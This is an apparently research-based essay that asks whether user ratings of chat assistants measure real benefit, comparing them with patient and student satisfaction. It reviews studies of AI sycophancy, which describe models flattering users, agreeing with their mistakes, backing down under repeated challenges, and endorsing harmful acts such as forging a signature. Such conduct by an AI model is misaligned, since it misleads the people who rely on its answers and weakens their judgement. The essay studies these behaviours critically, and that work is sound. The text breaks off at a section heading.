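Fenton and colleagues suggest a mechanism that resembles sycophancy. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, and they are more satisfied when doctors agree, as doctors often do. Unnecessary treatment costs money and sometimes causes harm. Fenton and colleagues also cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order services such as advanced scans for recent low back pain.

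The study can't show that satisfaction, or the care that produced it, caused deaths, because it didn't randomly assign patients to doctors. Sicker people may depend on their doctors more and appreciate them more, and they are also more likely to die. When the researchers excluded patients with both poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the excess risk rose to 44%. This is evidence against the idea that the sickest patients explain the result, but the groups may have differed in other ways that the survey didn't record.

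The size of the result is a reason for caution. A commentary quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction* points out that the excess in deaths was far larger than the excess in hospital admissions and other more immediate outcomes. If overtreatment were the cause, one might expect a bigger difference in treatment, so some of the mortality gap is probably due to something else.

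Some evidence also favours satisfaction. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that satisfied patients are more likely to follow their doctors' recommendations, which should help them when the recommendations are good. In their own data, the more satisfied groups used emergency departments somewhat less. They also cite several studies in which doctors turned down a request but kept the patient's goodwill by taking time to address the worry behind it. These studies suggest that chat assistants can give candid answers that users still like. Those consultations took longer, however, and a doctor paid for satisfaction may find it easier to order a scan the patient requests.

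Fenton later said that satisfaction is only weakly connected to quality because patients usually can't see the technical quality of their care, according to Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan's *How to balance patient satisfaction and quality care*. They can tell whether a doctor listened, but not whether the doctor chose the right drug. Chat users are in much the same position when they ask about medicine or law, because people who could check the answer often wouldn't need to ask.

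### Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

Universities use student ratings to decide hiring, promotion and pay. It is easier to test whether ratings track the outcome that matters in universities than in hospitals, because exams measure at least part of that outcome and a few institutions assign students to teachers at random.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned them to professors for introductory calculus and for the required later courses that built on it. Every calculus professor taught from the same syllabus, and every student sat the same exams. Professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor couldn't give their own class an advantage. The study could therefore measure each calculus professor's effect on marks both in calculus and in the later courses.

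Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to get better ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), but those whose students did well later tended to get worse ratings (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for students' later results had the sixth-best ratings. Carrell and West suspect that some less experienced professors taught closely to the exam while more experienced ones gave students a deeper understanding, but they say this is speculation.

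This is an unusually close parallel to the problem with chat ratings. Students rated how well the course seemed to be going at the time, and those ratings were negatively related to later achievement, which they couldn't yet see. The negative relationship shouldn't be given too much weight, though, because the effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' marks by about 5% of a standard deviation. Across all subjects, Carrell and West described ratings as poor predictors of later achievement, a weaker finding than the one for calculus.

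A larger body of research compares teacher ratings with exam results in the same course. Typically, several teachers each teach a section of one course, all students take the same final exam, and researchers check whether the higher-rated teachers' sections score higher. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen found an average correlation of 0.43, and universities relied on this finding for decades as evidence that ratings work.

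Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.23. Many of the studies had ten sections or fewer, and the highest correlations came from the small ones. We would expect this pattern if journals favoured significant results, since a study of five sections needs a correlation of about 0.88 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.12. In the 34 studies that also controlled for students' earlier ability or knowledge, the corrected average was −0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.07. Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from the professors they rate highly.

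That conclusion may be a little too strong, because exam averages are a noisy measure of teaching. If professors differ as little as they did at the Air Force Academy, chance differences among 20 students affect a class's average about four times as much as the professor does. Even a perfect rating of teaching would then correlate with class averages at only about 0.2. The interval found by Uttl and colleagues rules out a rating that good, but not one that tracks teaching weakly. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence for promotion decisions.

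Defenders of student ratings reply that ratings do track learning when the questions are specific. *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (Benton and Li, 2019) describes a study in which students rated their own progress on a course's objectives. Their ratings on the objectives that mattered for the course were positively correlated with results on four of five exams, while their ratings on the unimportant ones were hardly correlated with results. This is encouraging, but it comes from one course, and both Benton and Li work for the IDEA Center, which produces rating forms. Benton and Li also criticise Carrell and West for asserting without citations that professors can inflate grades to win better ratings. That criticism is fair, but it concerns only the paper's introduction, not its random assignment or results.

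The other reply is that critics are attacking a misuse of ratings. Linse (2017), in *Interpreting and using student ratings data*, writes that ratings record students' perceptions and were never meant to be a proxy for learning. She recommends looking at the spread of scores as well as the average, and treating a pattern of low scores as a sign that a teacher needs help.

Linse's defence fits Messick's view that a rating is valid or invalid for a particular use. It also means giving up the claim a chat developer would most like to make, that a higher score shows the new model is better for people. And students are better placed to judge than most chat users, because they rate a teacher after most of a term in that teacher's class.

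## What do users reward when they rate an answer?

Users may give an answer a thumbs-up because it is accurate, because they like its tone or layout, or because it agrees with them. Researchers have estimated how much users reward agreement by studying which answers people choose, and by giving people assistants that differ in how readily they agree.

### Matching the user's beliefs

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people favored answers that agreed with them in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between answers, collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict which answer people had chosen, and were right for 71.3% of the choices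 held back for testing, about the same accuracy as a large preference model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer users chose, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Truthfulness also helped, so when an answer agreed with a user's mistake, the agreement raised its chance of being chosen and the falsehood lowered it.

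In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers to each of 266 misconceptions, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained why the belief was wrong. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

These crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so when they chose the wrong answer, it was probably because they found it convincing rather than flattering. A user who holds the misconception has both reasons to prefer the wrong answer.

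Users' ratings also seem to depend on how an assistant corrects them. Anthropic trained the preference model behind Claude 2 partly on human choices. The model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it fits the studies of doctors who refused a request and kept the patient's goodwill by spending time on the worry behind it.

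### Does agreement win when the user is wrong?

Sharma and colleagues' main analysis didn't separate unwarranted agreement from agreement with users who were right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for three sets of human choices.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade answers. The model identifies the claims a user makes and labels each one, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). An answer counts as unwarranted agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The model matched human judgements on 92% of 299 examples and on 93% of another 99 held-back examples.

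They graded 41,783 instances in which the user had made at least one claim. Their main measure is the agreeability win–loss margin:

margin = P(chosen answer is more agreeable) − P(chosen answer is less agreeable).

A margin of zero means that agreeable answers win as often as they lose. The datasets differ in who made the choices:

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs compared | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
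|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models, judging answers to their own prompts | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, each choosing among four answers | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

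Many pairs were equally agreeable, so the margins make the preference look weaker than it is. Among pairs that differed, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference in the first two is real, but people still chose the less agreeable answer in about two of every five such pairs.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. In HH-RLHF, the margin was 14.5% for valid factual claims and only 3.4% for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only unwarranted agreement, the chosen answer was 2.3 percentage points more likely than the rejected one to contain it in HH-RLHF, 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 points in Community Alignment.

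Those gaps may be slightly too small because the grader makes mistakes, and random mistakes shrink a gap. Two other language models regraded many of the answers and agreed with the first grader on 71% and 78% of the flags for unwarranted agreement. If the graders' errors are independent, the true gaps could be about 50% larger, but still only 3 or 4 points. All three graders found a positive agreeability margin in every dataset.

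### Who is asked, and how

Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ widely on moral and interpersonal claims, though the averages don't show it. An example of such a claim is the man's view that his friend is overreacting after he left her waiting with a van. When the claim was invalid, the margin was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena and −2.3% in Community Alignment. If we treat equally agreeable answers as coin tosses, a margin of +23.4% means that the more agreeable answer wins about 62% of the time.

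Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported results for any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, the Arena figure would be uncertain by about 14 points either way, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The small negative figure for Community Alignment could easily be zero.

One likely reason for the difference is that Arena visitors judge answers to their own prompts. Someone who has just described a quarrel has a stake in being told they were right, while an annotator doesn't. The instructions also differ. Arena visitors pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values, so its annotators may have thought harder about what a good answer should do.

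The datasets also contain different kinds of conversations. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement, and people in such conversations preferred validation more strongly. When Arena users had made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5%, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. As the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

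Nationality isn't a simple explanation. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the margin was +10.1% for invalid factual claims but −14.2% for contested claims that users made about themselves. To measure how much the rater's role matters, researchers would need both the people who asked and people who didn't to rate the same answers. These datasets don't allow that comparison.

A developer's thumbs-up clicks and A/B tests most resemble Chatbot Arena, because the person rating the answer is the one who asked the question. Paid annotators rate answers to other people's questions, so they could dislike an answer that the user who asked would reward. But Arena visitors aren't typical users either. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, notes that the site attracts researchers, engineers and enthusiasts, who may be unusually sensitive to small differences between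 answers.

### What happens when an assistant agrees less, or more?

Existing choices can show that agreement and approval go together, but agreeable answers may also be better written or friendlier. An experiment can change the assistant's behaviour directly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas:

- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to correct errors directly, and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change.
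- The baseline had no extra instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user first and raised any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had instructions never to say that the user was wrong, and to back down when challenged.

Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through published tests. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test in which no user expressed an opinion, so the instructions had barely changed the model's general knowledge. But they greatly affected its answers under pressure. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective persona was still correct on 82% of questions and the hard-sycophantic persona on 9%.

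They then recruited 200 Americans to discuss three policy questions with a randomly assigned persona. One question was whether a four-day week should become standard. A separate group of 198 wrote two emails, asked their persona for feedback at least twice, and revised the emails themselves. An automated grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which persona had helped.

| Persona | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of the same conflict | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction compared with objective (5-point scale) | Average gain in email score |
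|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 82% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 50% | 25% | 60% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 59% | 41% | 45% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 72% | 63% | 9% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People who discussed policy with the objective persona were less satisfied than those in any other group and felt that it respected their views less. They also trusted it less than the baseline. These differences are large for a five-point scale. For example, the average respect rating was 3.66 for the objective persona and 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one.

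The experiment doesn't show that users prefer false answers, because they were discussing policy questions that have no agreed answer. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests. The objective persona was also instructed to be direct, keep answers short and skip unnecessary praise, so its users may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two. A fifth persona that was just as willing to disagree but much warmer would have helped to do so.

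People may have felt challenged by the objective persona. They became less confident in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. However, the evidence for a difference across the four personas was borderline after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Becoming less sure about a contested policy can be a reasonable response to a good counterargument, but people may not enjoy a chat that has this effect.

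Making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline didn't raise its ratings. The baseline was already quite agreeable, and users may want a certain amount of agreement without rewarding much more. If so, the fixed weight on agreement in the simple model of ratings and benefit is wrong, because users would rate an ordinary assistant lower if it agreed less but not much higher if it agreed more.

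Naveed and Fain cite other experiments, by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic responses about interpersonal conflicts. People are more likely to want an ally in their own quarrel than in a discussion of plastic bags.

### How much can "no significant difference" tell us?

In Naveed and Fain's study, the sycophantic personas didn't get significantly better ratings than the baseline, and the final emails didn't differ significantly in quality. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a difference in either ratings or quality that was large enough to matter.

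The published comparisons imply that satisfaction was 0.12 points lower with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the baseline. The comparisons with the objective persona have a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If this comparison is equally precise, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of about 0.2. The study is therefore good evidence that extreme sycophancy doesn't make people much more satisfied in short policy discussions, but it can't rule out a small gain. The true difference would have to be about 0.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A company testing a model on hundreds of thousands of users could detect a far smaller gain and launch the model because of it.

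After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, emails written with the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the baseline (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.18). The interval rules out a difference of half a point, but the average email improved by only 0.30 points between the first and final drafts, and the interval includes an advantage for the objective persona of more than half that amount. The objective persona could therefore have been noticeably more useful than the baseline, or somewhat less useful, without the study detecting it.

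The task also made it hard to detect a difference between the personas. Nearly two-thirds of participants rated their English as advanced, and the writing tasks were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours. Every persona was instructed to give feedback on grammar, clarity and completeness, which a sycophantic assistant can also do. The result is mild evidence that sycophancy does little harm when someone wants help with a routine email, but it is little guide to what happens when someone wants to know whether a business plan is any good.

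### Tone, length and bold type

Besides agreement, users reward features that have nothing to do with whether they are right, such as a positive tone. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, used a language model to classify the tone of the competing models' answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone, emoji and formatting, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

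A cheerful assistant can still tell users firmly that they've made a mistake. Users also don't always want cheerfulness. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. The analysis is observational, and better models may also be more upbeat, which could explain some of the apparent preference for cheerful answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found no general preference for flattery in a controlled comparison. For each of 100 questions that expressed an opinion, a language model rewrote an answer to be more sycophantic while keeping the rest similar. Human judges chose the sycophantic version about half the time. With 100 pairs, the study could have missed a preference of up to 10 percentage points in either direction, and these judges too were rating answers to other people's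 questions. The flattery was also obvious, with one example praising the user's "insightful question" about whether exercise is healthy.

Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer that uses such a judge as a cheap substitute for human ratings could reward flattery that people wouldn't reward.

Layout also affects choices. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that Chatbot Arena's ranking changed after adjustment for length and formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent's *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. It estimated how votes changed with each measured feature while holding the model and the other measured features constant.

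An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. If the two answers were otherwise equal, it would win about 53% of the time instead of 50%. Longer answers had 8% higher odds, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. Each effect is small, but they add up when a model consistently writes in the favoured style. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

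The advantage of bold text was 16% when people voted after a single exchange but only 3% when they voted after several. People may pay less attention to appearance as they get further into a problem, but those who keep talking may also differ from those who don't.

Style can contribute to an answer's quality. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether removing the influence of style would bring compar:IA's ranking closer to tests of ability, and found that it didn't. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjustment for formatting, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.64 after adjustment for every feature. An adjustment meant to remove bias may therefore also remove some information about quality.

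### Do ratings detect real faults?

That correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that users notice ability. Caoui reached a similar conclusion from votes on Chatbot Arena in 2024 and 2025. People tended to choose answers from models with high benchmark scores, and models that did well on knowledge tests had an advantage on every kind of request. Caoui's preliminary estimate is that more capable models accounted for 61% of the improvement in what the average user got from chat assistants between July 2024 and July 2025, and changes in tone, readability and formatting accounted for the rest.

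Greater capability accounted for 71% of the improvement in coding but only a little over half in practical guidance. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, while someone asking for advice about a difficult colleague has more reason to judge the answer by how it sounds.

Caoui also found that users strongly disliked tentative answers. This can be a sensible reaction to an assistant that hedges about everything. But when the evidence is uncertain, a tentative answer is the accurate one, and penalising it rewards false confidence.

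Users seem to notice when an assistant wrongly contradicts them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one pushed back against a valid claim. Arena visitors chose the other answer about three times in four, and people in the other two datasets did so about three times in five. This preference is stronger than the one for unwarranted agreement, so some of the apparent taste for agreement may be a justified dislike of being wrongly corrected. But someone who dislikes every correction would make the same choice, so the preference doesn't prove good judgement.

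None of this shows that a low rating usually marks an error. Agreement between rankings is also a weak guide to a release decision, because the rankings cover models of very different ability, while a developer is usually comparing two similar ones. In July 2026, compar:IA's unadjusted ranking had Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5th place and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 15th, although Pro scored much higher on the Epoch index (154.9 against 140.3). After adjusting for style, Pro ranked 15 places behind Flash. French users may have had good reasons to prefer Flash, such as clearer writing, but anyone who read the votes as a measure of ability would have picked the weaker model.

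A developer could get better evidence by having experts check a random sample of answers that real users had rated. It could then calculate how many thumbs-down answers contained a serious error and, more importantly, how many answers with serious errors received a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues' misconception test comes closest to this, because the researchers knew which answer was false. Its raters caught most of the falsehoods but missed more of the difficult ones, which users most need an assistant to catch.

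### How large is the reward for agreement?

On average, users reward unwarranted agreement only slightly. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of two answers contained unwarranted agreement, people chose that answer about 55% of the time. Suppose a new model is identical to the old one except that it wrongly agrees with users in an extra 10% of answers. At that rate, it would win 50.5% of comparisons with the old model. A test with 2,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 2.2 points and wouldn't detect the difference. With 100,000 comparisons, the margin falls to 0.3 points, and the more sycophantic model would probably win by a statistically significant amount.

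An ordinary improvement could easily outweigh an effect of that size. If another model were better in 10% of its answers and users noticed 80% of the time, it would win 53% of comparisons. For most requests, then, a clear lead in ratings is more likely to come from usefulness or presentation than from agreement with users' mistakes.

The reward varies widely, however. It was close to zero among Community Alignment's annotators and largest when Arena visitors made invalid claims about morals or relationships. Such claims are a small part of what people bring to a chat assistant, so the overall approval rate would barely change if a model became much worse at handling them.

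## Does agreeable advice harm judgement and the will to make amends?

The more harm agreeable advice does, the more users' preference for it matters to a release decision. Two large studies from 2026 measured the effects of agreeable advice, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, the advice left people less willing to make up after a conflict. In the other, people who consulted an agreeable chatbot made less extreme decisions than people who consulted nobody.

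### How often do models take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, began by testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist for comparison;
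- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts whose top comment said yes;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent or forging a supervisor's signature.

The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the measure was

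endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals).

On the advice requests, the models' approval rate averaged 87% and the human advisers' averaged 39%. The models approved more than twice as often, a gap of 48 percentage points, so "49% more often" understates the difference.

However, the formula leaves out every answer that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. These made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). If we count all answers, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The models still approved twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points. Cheng and colleagues excluded the unclear answers because human annotators couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. They report that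 other ways of counting give a similar pattern, although two of the 11 models then approved no more often than people.

On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% by design, since the researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the poster. A coin toss would also clear half of these people, so we can't tell from the 51% whether the models favour the user or just judge badly. To find out, we would need to know how often the same models blame posters whom Reddit cleared. Either way, a person whom Reddit blamed had an even chance of hearing the opposite from a chatbot.

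The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a clear position. The rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model and 29% for Claude to 67% for GPT-4o and 71% for DeepSeek, so a high rate of approval isn't inevitable.

### What did agreement do to people in a conflict?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, and published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. In one conflict, a man spends Christmas at the home of his brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. He tells his parents and then his siblings that his own wife is pregnant, and his sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Participants read a reply telling him either that he had been thoughtful and had done nothing wrong, or that he had been insensitive.

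The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling off a party's guest list, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half of them used a version instructed to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the rest used one instructed to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathic.

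Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change aspects of themselves. The average of the last three ratings measures willingness to repair the conflict, which is a prosocial intention, meaning a stated willingness to act for another's benefit.

The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the affirming model than with the disapproving one, in points on a roughly seven-point scale. The estimates for the first two experiments apply to neutral-toned replies that participants believed came from an AI.

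| Outcome | Imagined conflict, experiment 1 (804 people) | Imagined conflict, experiment 2 (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
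| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat had the smallest effects, perhaps because people know more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's and so depend less on the reply. The effects were still substantial, with willingness to repair 10% lower with the affirming model (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75 points) and participants feeling 25% more in the right. The published intervals imply an effect size d (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.3 for willingness to repair and 0.6 for feeling in the right.

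Participants gave better ratings to the model that left them less willing to apologise. An A/B test that used these ratings to choose which of the two models to release would have favoured that model.

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a letter to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving reply and 50% after the affirming one. A letter is closer to real behaviour than a rating is, but the writers were role-playing and nobody received the letters. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants were also told to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", so someone who had just read that they were in the wrong could easily begin by admitting it.

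In the chat logs, the affirming model mentioned the other person less often and brought up that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, which may be one reason for the effect. The man who left his friend waiting with a van could talk to such a model for eight rounds without having to think about how the wait affected her.

### Harmful compared with what?

None of the experiments had a neutral model or a group that received no advice. The gap of 0.49 points in the live chats could have arisen because agreement made people less willing to repair the conflict, because disapproval made them more willing, or both. The experiments therefore can't show that people would have been better off without the agreeable chatbot.

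The disapproving model was also a questionable standard of good advice. For the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, where there were reasonable arguments for either side. Some participants had presumably done little wrong, but the disapproving model was instructed to tell them that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. These participants may have been right to feel less need to apologise after talking to the affirming model, and to rate the disapproving one lower. Nobody judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so it is unclear how much of the affirming model's agreement was unwarranted.

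Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no neutral group, but say that people often took "neutral" answers as implicit approval. If neutral answers work much like approval, then most of the 0.49-point difference probably came from the disapproving model, and the experiment is stronger evidence that being challenged helps people than that being flattered harms them.

They also reply that the affirming model was realistic. When they gave the participants' conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the affirming model's than to the disapproving model's. The two models were continuing chats that an experimental model had begun, which may have influenced them. Even so, the result suggests that people who asked ordinary assistants about a conflict were getting something like the affirming version.

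The imagined conflicts have a clearer standard, since Reddit users judged the person to be in the wrong in all four. But their verdicts come from one website and aren't always obvious. In one conflict, a mother defends her 16-year-old daughter, who had refused to cook dinner for the aunt they were staying with. For the audit, Cheng and colleagues compared Reddit verdicts with the judgements of paid crowdworkers and got similar results. The findings are therefore less likely to depend on the habits of one forum, but both groups could still share the norms of American internet users.

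The researchers also found that the effects on people's judgement barely changed with participants' age, personality or familiarity with AI, the tone of the reply, or whether participants thought a human had written it. These checks make the differences hard to dismiss as a fluke, but the comparison group is still missing.

All the main outcomes were questionnaire answers given minutes after the conversation. Someone who agrees that "I should apologize" may not do it, and people's feelings about a conflict may change overnight or after they talk to a friend. The experiments are strong evidence that an assistant's verdict changes what people intend to do about a conflict, but much weaker evidence about how many friendships an agreeable assistant would damage.

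A later study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. In a three-week experiment, the researchers found that users of the sycophantic model became less satisfied with their social lives. They suspected that the model had turned users against the people they had argued with, and tested this on another 1,099 people. After one conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic model didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, nor were they less inclined to consider the other person's perspective.

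The neutral model in their main studies was GPT-4o without instructions about which side to take, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. If half of the 1,099 people talked to each model, the follow-up had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17. It would almost certainly have detected one as large as the effect on willingness to repair in Cheng's live chats. Cheng and Lee also co-wrote the follow-up, so we can't attribute the difference to a rival team trying to disprove their work.

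However, the follow-up didn't measure the same things. A person can see the friend's point of view, not blame her, and still feel no need to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues also report the result only briefly, in a footnote, without the size of the differences. The result counts against the idea that flattery makes people think worse of the other person in a conflict, but it doesn't show whether flattery makes them less willing to make amends.

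### Can an agreeable chatbot improve decisions?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who decided without AI, a group that Cheng's experiments lacked. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists commonly study. Participants divided money between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill, contributed to a shared fund, or chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most tasks involved real payments.

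For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a lot or a little. They then made the decision without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes. Everyone experienced all three conditions on different tasks, in random order.

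The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks. If people took this at face value, those who were leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as

divergence = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down.

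Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, those leaning up chose 0.11 standard deviations lower and those leaning down chose 0.10 higher. This narrowed the gap by 0.22 (95% confidence interval about 0.15 to 0.28), or roughly a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

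The more sycophantic version removed most of this moderating effect. Supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be zero. But the extra sycophancy didn't leave people more extreme than if they had never consulted the chatbot.

Advice that makes people's choices converge could leave them worse off. Two people with different tastes may have good reasons to save different amounts, and moving both towards the middle may suit neither. The evidence of benefit is better for tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, where the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but there is no independent way to check whether they had.

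### Why didn't the flattery push people further?

Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot gave people useful information and that people allowed for its bias. A simplified version of their model is

user's conclusion = honest assessment + (actual slant − expected slant).

Suppose a woman is leaning towards putting most of her savings into shares. An honest adviser would recommend 50%, but the chatbot recommends 60% to please her. If she expects it to exaggerate by 10 points, she learns that about 50% is right. If a more sycophantic version recommends 70%, she subtracts the same 10 points and ends up at 60%. Even the first version will mislead a user who doesn't expect flattery.

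This explanation fits the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot and the stronger convergence among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. Decisions converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments, but not in those that were merely longer. These are correlations within the experiment, however, and frequent users may differ from other people in ways unrelated to expecting flattery.

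Conlon and Schwardmann's result is probably not specific to the two models they used, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, at least for decisions like those in their study. They sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the study's ordinary chatbot, none was as sycophantic as its more sycophantic version, and sycophancy had shown no clear trend since 2024.

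It is much less certain whether this extends to personal conflicts. Several of the tasks involved fairness or generosity, and the chatbot affected those no differently from the others. But sending part of $3 to a stranger isn't much like admitting to a friend that you let her down, because nobody's pride is at stake and there is no shared history to reinterpret. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve people's identity.

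### Politics, number puzzles and broken code

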